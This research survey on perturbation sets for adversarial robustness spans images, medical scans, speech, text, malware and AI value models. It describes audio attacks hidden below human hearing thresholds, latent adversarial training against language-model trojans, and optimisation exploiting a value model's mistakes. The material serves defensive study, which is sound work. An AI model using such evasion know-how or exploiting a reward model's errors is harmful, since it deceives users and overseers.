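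A localized GAN generates variations of a given image. It made more detailed pictures than the autoencoder but gave worse results, which Yu and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety. The quality of the learned manifold also mattered in a toy problem with two concentric rings of points, six of them labelled. The error was 23.80 per cent with the pixel ball, 12.45 per cent with a rough autoencoder and zero with the true rings.

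Combining the tangent and normal penalties gave the best result in every comparison, but the gain may not come entirely from the autoencoder. On CIFAR-10, the tangent penalty alone had an error of 13.87 per cent and the normal penalty alone 15.91 per cent, both worse than the pixel ball. The combined method searches for two perturbations per image and has two adjustable radii, while the pixel method searches for one perturbation and has one radius. Training with two pixel balls of different sizes would have been a useful control. None of the experiments measured accuracy under attack.

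Both methods are now of historical interest. *MixMatch* (2019), which trains on the model's own guesses for unlabelled images, greatly reduced the number of labels needed. With 250 labels on CIFAR-10, it reports an error of 11.08 per cent, compared with 36.03 per cent for virtual adversarial training. *FixMatch* (2020) reached 11.39 per cent with only 40 labels. It treats a confident prediction on a slightly altered image as the label for a heavily altered copy, so it defines closeness by alterations that people have chosen as harmless rather than by a pixel ball or an autoencoder. *CGMatch* (2025) lists an error of 4.97 per cent with 40 labels for a later method called FreeMatch.

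Pretrained encoders have since reduced the need for unlabelled images as well. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) found that fine-tuning such an encoder on a few labelled images per class can match or beat methods that also use unlabelled images. Whoever trained the encoder has already collected most of the data, but this approach works only if the encoder's features suit the new images.

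### Everyday metrics on medical images

Most perceptual metrics are trained on photographs of everyday objects, and medical images can differ from these in the details that matter most. According to *M3-Score* (2026), LPIPS carries the bias of its ImageNet network over to X-rays and scans. SSIM, an older formula, is not a safe alternative because it can miss local structural errors in these images.

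Whether a metric needs a network trained on medical images seems to depend on the type of scan. Grutman and Ilovitsh (2026), in *UltraPIPS*, studied ultrasound, whose grainy speckle looks unlike the texture of a photograph. They simulated changes to heart scans, such as a turned probe, and checked whether each distance rose as a classifier lost confidence or a segmentation network got worse. As a group, distances from three ultrasound networks followed these declines more closely than distances from networks trained on photographs. But one of the three did worse than an ImageNet network of similar design, and only a few of all the networks consistently beat L2.

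This test is awkward for robustness. A perturbation set should contain the changes that a classifier ought to withstand, but a distance that rises whenever the classifier loses confidence reflects the classifier's weaknesses.

In their second, more informative experiment, Grutman and Ilovitsh trained networks to reproduce ultrasound scans by minimising L2 plus an LPIPS-style distance, then compared the results with the originals. The table shows the average SSIM, where 1 is a perfect copy.

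| Distance used in training | Scans of ovarian follicles | Scans of the prostate |
|---|---|---|
| L2 alone | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| L2 and networks trained on photographs | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| L2 and networks trained on various medical images | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| L2 and networks trained on ultrasound | 0.70 | 0.55 |

L2 alone gave the most accurate copies but blurred the speckle. The networks trained on photographs or general medical images produced realistic texture, but they also added false details and, in one example, bent the tissue between two follicles. An adversarial search limited by distance in these networks' feature spaces could make similar changes to the anatomy without exceeding the limit.

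MRI scans seem to cause fewer problems. Grutman and Ilovitsh cite an earlier MRI study in which networks trained on medical images gave no better reconstructions than networks trained on ImageNet. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) compares LPIPS with a distance learned from MRI scans. Both distances were highly sensitive to noise, blur and motion, but changed very little when the whole image shifted by some pixels.

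Grutman and Ilovitsh did not compare their ultrasound distances with human judgements. For MRI, researchers have used radiologists' judgements to check metrics and to train them. *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (2026) describes two networks that learned from radiologists' preferences between artificially damaged scans. The networks predicted expert rankings 75.2 and 79.2 per cent of the time, while radiologists agreed with one another only 61.5 per cent of the time. Radiologists also agreed more often when they ranked images (70.4 per cent) than when they rated them on a scale (25 per cent). But a preference for a cleaner scan doesn't show that a small lesion has survived, and the lesion determines the correct answer for a diagnostic model.

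Many satellite images contain infrared or radar measurements, but LPIPS accepts only red, green and blue channels. Leaving out the other bands would prevent it from detecting any change confined to them.

### Autoencoders on unfamiliar images

An autoencoder trained on photographs may also lose medically important details. Varma and colleagues tested this by training classifiers on autoencoder codes instead of the images, in five tasks with mammograms and bone X-rays. They scored each classifier by AUROC, which for a yes-or-no task is the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

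| Input to the classifier | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full-resolution image | 69.2% |
| Image shrunk to a sixteenth of its area by ordinary resizing | 67.5–67.9% |
| Codes from two autoencoders trained on photographs | 63.2% and 64.6% |
| Code from the medical autoencoder | 69.5% |

The codes from the photographic autoencoders did worse than a shrunken image, even though they contained three times as many numbers as the shrunken image or the best medical code. The codes may still have contained some of the detail in a form that the classifier, which was designed for images, could not easily use. But if a code omits a fracture, smoothness in code distance would require the classifier to give the same diagnosis whether or not the fracture is there.

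A medical autoencoder doesn't necessarily need examples of every body part. Varma and colleagues trained one without bone X-rays, yet classifiers using its codes scored 84.6 per cent at estimating bone age, compared with 80.2 for full-resolution images. For wrist fractures, which can be much finer details, classifiers using the codes scored 70.3 per cent, compared with 73.7 for full-resolution images and 70.5 to 71.2 for ordinary resizing.

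## What changes when the input is sound, text or a program?

Any pixel in an image can get slightly brighter or darker without affecting the others, and a person can look at the result to check whether the label still fits. Sound recordings also allow small changes, which a person can check by listening. In text, however, the smallest possible change replaces a whole character or word, and a program may stop working when a single instruction changes.

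### Changes hidden by louder sounds

People can hear a sound only above a certain level, which depends on its frequency and on what else is playing. Very low and very high sounds have to be stronger to be heard than those in between. A loud tone raises the level needed to hear sounds at nearby frequencies, an effect called frequency masking. It also hides quieter sounds at its own frequency for up to a few hundred milliseconds after it stops, while the listener's hearing recovers.

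An input-space metric for sound can use these effects to work out how much change is inaudible at each moment and frequency. Software first cuts the recording into short frames and measures the strength of each frequency in them. The procedure in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) then looks for maskers, which are peaks in the spectrum strong enough to hear in silence, and works out how much they hide. Noise-like maskers hide more than pure tones do, but the procedure treats them all as tones, so any error tends to make the threshold too low rather than too high. If H_x(n, k) is the threshold in frame n at frequency k, the perturbation set is

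S(x) = { x + δ : the strength of δ in frame n at frequency k is at most H_x(n, k), for all n and k }

Suppose a tone at 1,000 Hz raises the threshold at 1,100 Hz from 5 to 40 decibels. Adding a 30-decibel sound at 1,100 Hz to that tone stays inside the set, but adding the same sound to silence does not. The L2 distance is the same in both cases. Because the threshold comes from the original recording, the distance from x to x′ can differ from the distance from x′ to x, so this distance isn't strictly a metric.

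In a listening test for *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), people heard a clear difference between recordings altered using hearing thresholds and recordings altered without them. They still usually rated the original higher than the threshold-limited versions, although for one recording of birdsong these often scored about the same as the original. A computed threshold is therefore a useful guide to what people can hear, but it doesn't guarantee that a change is inaudible.

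In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) used hearing thresholds as a defence. They built a filter that deletes every frequency component whose strength is at most H(n, k) + Φ, where Φ is an adjustable margin in decibels. The filter also removes everything below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. They then retrained Kaldi, an open-source speech recogniser, on about 81 hours of filtered speech, without searching a perturbation set.

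A filter that deletes the inaudible components of a recording is a fixed feature map, so recordings that differ only in those components have the same features. But some inaudible changes can still pass through the filter, because it keeps any component loud enough to hear, along with any slight change to that component.

Ordinary Kaldi relied on sounds that people can't hear. Its word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words, rose from 5.9 to 8.7 per cent when filtering removed those sounds. The retrained version's rate rose only from 6.1 to 6.3 per cent when it received unfiltered speech.

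Eisenhofer and colleagues aimed to make attacks audible rather than to stop them all, since an attacker can always replace a recording with the spoken command. They tested an attack designed to account for the filter on 50 short speech recordings, with no limit on the noise it could add. In the last column of the table, 10 decibels means the speech has ten times as much energy as the added noise, and a negative value means the noise has more energy than the speech.

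| System | Successful attacks | Speech relative to added noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, attack hidden below hearing thresholds | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Filter with a margin of 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Margin of 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Margin of 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Margin of 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Margin of 14 dB | 0 of 50 | none succeeded |

With a margin of 0, the filter deletes only sounds people shouldn't be able to hear, apart from the frequencies it always cuts off. Every attack still succeeded but needed moderately more noise. Most of the protection came from larger margins, which also delete audible sounds. At a margin of 14 decibels, the word error rate reached 7.8 per cent. The paper's main figure, an average of 24.3 decibels more noise, compares the first row with the margin of 12 and so is based on two successful attacks.

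In the listening test, 355 people rated the quality of speech, music and birdsong. Each recording came in six versions: the original, a deliberately ruined copy, one attack on ordinary Kaldi and three on filtered systems. Eisenhofer and colleagues conclude that people can easily tell attacks on the filtered systems from clean recordings and from attacks on ordinary Kaldi. They picked the cleanest successful attacks on the 12-decibel system, which made this harder to show. However, part of the large effect was guaranteed, because their main statistic measures differences among all six versions and they excluded anyone who couldn't tell the original from the ruined copy.

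### Three distances between sentences

Edit distance counts how many characters or words someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. It is easy to compute, but it has little to do with meaning:

| Change to "The film was good" | Character edits | Word edits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The film was gopd" | 1 | 1 | Same |
| "The film was not good" | 4 | 1 | Opposite |
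| "The movie was great" | 9 | 2 | Nearly the same |

Any limit high enough to include the last sentence also includes the negation. Even a limit of one character can allow the meaning to be reversed, since "The drug is not safe" and "The drug is now safe" differ by a single letter.

Word substitution sets avoid this problem by listing the allowed replacements for each word. If "film" may become "movie", and "good" may become "great" or "fine", the set contains 2 × 3 = 6 sentences. It excludes the negation because substitution can't insert a word, but it also excludes typing errors and looser paraphrases such as "I enjoyed the film". The set for a 20-word sentence with five options for each word contains about 95 trillion versions, so training can search only a small part of it.

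The lists can also be wrong, because whether two words are interchangeable depends on the sentence. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) give an example in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, where a synonym attack turns "poorly executed comedy" into "faintly executed comedy". They count such attacks as realistic, but "faintly" sounds odd here and weakens the criticism.

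Sentence-embedding distance is a feature distance like those used for images, but computed with a sentence encoder. It can be small between a sentence and a paraphrase that shares no words with it. But a sentence and its negation have the same topic and nearly all the same words, so an encoder that mostly captures topic will place them close together. Whether the distance separates them depends on whether the encoder's training required it to tell such sentences apart.

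Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether training on one kind of text change protects against another. They trained a small language model, DistilBERT, on sentences with altered characters, such as "pKorly", and then attacked it with synonyms. On film reviews, this training raised accuracy under the synonym attack PWWS from 12.2 to 19.6 per cent, while training on a different synonym attack raised it to 27.5 per cent. On offensive tweets, accuracy was 18.5 per cent without robust training, 28.0 after training on altered characters and 45.0 after training on synonyms. Training on altered characters for up to four times as long still gave lower accuracy than training on synonyms. The best models still failed on more than half of the attacked sentences.

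### Changing activations instead of words

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) explains that computer vision methods are hard to transfer to language models because text consists of separate tokens and the models generate it one token at a time. A gradient can show how to change a token's numerical representation, but the changed representation usually doesn't match any actual token.

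Latent adversarial training avoids searching over text. It splits the model into lower layers h and upper layers g, and perturbs the activations between them:

minimise over θ the average of max { L(g_θ(h_θ(x) + δ), y) : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

The search can use gradients because activations vary continuously. It also needs no metric on text, since ε limits the change in the activations.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, proposed latent adversarial training for failures that developers haven't found and so can't include in ordinary adversarial training. They used latent perturbations to defend against classes of attack left out of training and to remove trojans, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger in the input sets off. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports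 that their approach significantly improved robustness to both. It also describes a later, targeted version that aims the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours.

Latent perturbations can help against trojans because they only have to imitate a trigger's effect on the model's activations. They don't require the trigger itself, which can be hard to find. On data from a 2023 competition, Maloyan reports that reconstructed triggers set off a model's trojans about 99 per cent of the time, but the search recovered only about 17 per cent of the true triggers, close to the baseline of 14 per cent. Training a model to ignore the reconstructed triggers could therefore leave the true ones working.

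The search adds computation. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, adversarial training typically takes eight to ten times as much computation as ordinary training. Latent searches can take somewhat less because each step passes only through the upper layers. In a model with 32 similar layers, perturbing the output of the eighth layer would save about a quarter of the computation per search step.

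The limit on activations has the same weaknesses as other feature distances. The activations of a harmless paraphrase may fall outside the limit, and some activations within it may represent a different meaning, such as the negation of the input. A change of meaning matters less if the same answer is right for a wide range of inputs, as when a model should refuse a whole category of dangerous requests.

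Many perturbed activations may also correspond to no possible text. Training on them could waste effort, or it could still protect against real inputs. Malware detection offers better evidence on this question, because researchers can build the altered program and check that it works.

### Features that no working program has

Malware detectors usually describe a program by a list of features, such as the permissions it requests or the web addresses it contains. Changing one entry in the list is easy, but there may be no program that matches the new list. Dyrmishi and colleagues give an example from network traffic, where three of the features are the number of bytes, the number of connections and the bytes per connection. The first must equal the product of the other two, so if only one of them changes, the list describes traffic that can't exist.

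In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) set out four conditions that a real change to a program must meet. The attacker must have a way to make the change, the program must still do what it did before, the result must look plausible to a person, and routine processing such as removing unused code must not undo the change. Meeting these conditions often changes other features. An attacker who wants to move the features from x to x + δ ends up at x + δ + η, where η is the side effects.

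Adding one feature to a program can bring in others that outweigh its effect. Suppose a detector adds up the weights of a program's features and flags any program with a score above zero. A malicious app scores 1, and adding a feature typical of harmless apps, with a weight of −2, would by itself lower the score to −1. If the code needed to add it also brings in two features with weights of 1.5 and 1, the score becomes 1.5 and the detector still flags the app.

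Pierazzi and colleagues prove two results about a set of feature changes that includes every change an attacker can make in a working program. First, if no change in the set fools the detector, no real attack will either. A defender can therefore safely include impossible changes in training, provided the set also contains all the possible ones. Second, if some change in the set does fool the detector, a real attack is certain to exist when the attacker can make every change in the set in a working program.

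When the input is a program, a norm ball in feature space usually doesn't contain all the attacks that can be carried out in practice. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that an attacker can insert many instructions that do nothing, which changes the features a lot but leaves the malicious behaviour intact. Removing a single JavaScript tag, however, is a tiny change that may break that behaviour.

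Pierazzi and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a dataset of about 170,000 Android apps. They tested an established detector, DREBIN, and a hardened version called Sec-SVM, which spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Their attack added code from harmless apps to malware without changing what the malware does. It evaded both detectors with every app it managed to build. The attack had to add more features to evade Sec-SVM, but the apps that did so had similar overall statistics to those that evaded DREBIN. Counting changed features therefore overstated how hard Sec-SVM was to evade.

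For malware, the natural perturbation set contains every program with the same malicious behaviour, however different the code, so it isn't a ball. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike, so researchers rely on tests.

### Does training on impossible changes help?

Tong and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on detectors of malicious PDF files. For feature-space training, they searched for feature lists that the detector would classify as harmless, with a penalty on the squared L2 distance from the original. They added these to the training data, retrained the detector and repeated the process. For realistic training, an attack modified actual files and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to check that they were still malicious. The table shows the share of 100 malicious test files for which the realistic attack failed to evade each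 detector.

| Detector | No robust training | Trained on feature changes | Trained on real files | Trained on feature changes, with some features fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013, file structure | 16% | 62% | 96% | 87% |
| Hidost, file structure | 2% | 70% | 98% | 100% |
| PDFRate, content as numbers | 2% | 100% | 96% | not applicable |
| PDFRate, content as yes or no | 100% | 100% | not needed | 100% |

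Ordinary feature-space training left a large gap for detectors based on file structure but none for content-based detectors. The last column shows a repair in which Tong and colleagues identified conserved features, which can't be changed in isolation without breaking the malware, and did not let the search alter them. SL2013 had only 8 such features among 6,087, and Hidost had 7 among 961. Holding these features constant also reduced the harm to ordinary performance, since feature-space training alone had made the detectors miss more malware at very low false-alarm rates.

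The advantage of training on real files shrank or disappeared when the attack changed. An attack that can only add features succeeded every time against most of the detectors trained on real files, but never against those trained on feature changes with conserved features fixed. A realistic attack tries only the changes its designers built in, whereas a feature-space search can try combinations that other attackers may use.

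Dyrmishi and colleagues asked the same question about text, Windows malware and botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The table gives accuracy under a realistic attack. The last column shows how similar the directions of unrealistic and realistic changes were, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles.

| Task | No robust training | Trained on unrealistic changes | Trained on realistic changes | Similarity of direction |
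|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% | 0.39 |
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% | 0.89 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% | 0.92 |
| Botnet, Neris data | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.88 |
| Botnet, Rbot data | 84.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.97 |
| Botnet, Virut data | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 0.90 |

In the botnet experiments, none of the unrealistic examples satisfied the known rules for network traffic, yet training on them gave complete protection. On the Neris data, both attacks relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port. For malware, training on unrealistic examples did not help, and using 6,000 instead of 1,500 made no difference. Training on examples that followed the known rules for program features did no better, giving an accuracy of 75.8 per cent.

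Similar directions can't be the whole explanation, since the text changes were about as similar in direction as the botnet changes but gave only partial protection. The size of the changes also mattered. The realistic malware changes moved a program's features about 42 times the distance to the nearest harmless program, while the unrealistic ones moved them about 2 per cent of that distance, so a small ball around the original features never reached the realistic changes. Some of the failure may also come from the set-up, because the detector had no gradients, so the ordinary gradient attack had to use a separate neural network.

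Training on realistic examples is slow. Dyrmishi and colleagues needed about 45 seconds to make one realistic malware example, compared with 0.002 seconds for an unrealistic one. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) generates its rewritten programs by attacking the undefended detector before robust training begins. These programs stay the same as the detector improves, whereas gradient attacks generate new examples for every batch of training data.

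McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *REPLICANT*, trained an Android malware detector against a learned attack that chooses from a fixed collection of real changes. After this training, both this attack and an earlier one succeeded at most 17 per cent of the time. Training on the earlier attack left the detector more than five times as vulnerable to the new one. The protection weakened as attackers gained kinds of change that the defender had not used. Updating the hardened detector with new programs in the usual way also made it less robust, so McFadden and colleagues had to modify the update procedure.

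Another approach uses no distance. Suppose attackers can only add features, and the detector is one-way, meaning that its score never falls when a program gains a feature. Then adding code cannot hide malware that the detector already flags. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) proves that every robust detector can be written as a one-way detector on suitable features. The main difficulty is finding those features. Pierazzi and colleagues cite an earlier one-way detector for Windows malware that had many false alarms and, on average, a 13 per cent lower detection rate.

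### When the input is a situation

Some plans for aligning AI systems with human values rely on a model that scores how good an action or its outcome is. Such a model may be right about nearly every ordinary situation and still be unsafe to optimise against, because a system that searches for the highest-scoring situation will tend to find the model's mistakes, much as an adversarial attack does.

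Critics in alignment discussions object that adversarial training needs a description of the changes an adversary can make and a correct label for each changed input. For images, researchers usually assume that every input in the perturbation set keeps the original label, but no known metric makes this assumption safe when the input is a situation.

For photographs, researchers can at least use a very small radius, because what people see determines the label. But whether a situation is good depends on facts that people may not see. Two glasses of water can look identical although one contains poison, and two contracts can differ by one word that ruins one of the parties. A good distance would have to reflect which details matter, and Tramèr and colleagues' proof implies that a distance fully aligned with the correct judgements would be enough to judge every case correctly.

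Malware researchers can run an altered program to see whether it is still malicious. When the input is a situation to be judged, the closest equivalent is to ask people to judge each altered version. This is slow and expensive, and a situation optimised to fool the model may also fool people. Latent adversarial training doesn't need a description of the possible changes, but it still relies on the original judgement being right for every perturbed activation.

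People who take this objection seriously disagree about how fundamental the problem is. Some suspect that the line between good and bad plans is intricate almost everywhere, because tiny differences in a plan can lead to very different outcomes. Smoothness under any ordinary distance would then be the wrong requirement near that line. Others reply that every plan still has a correct answer, however intricate the line, and that the failure to learn those answers is a limitation of current training methods.
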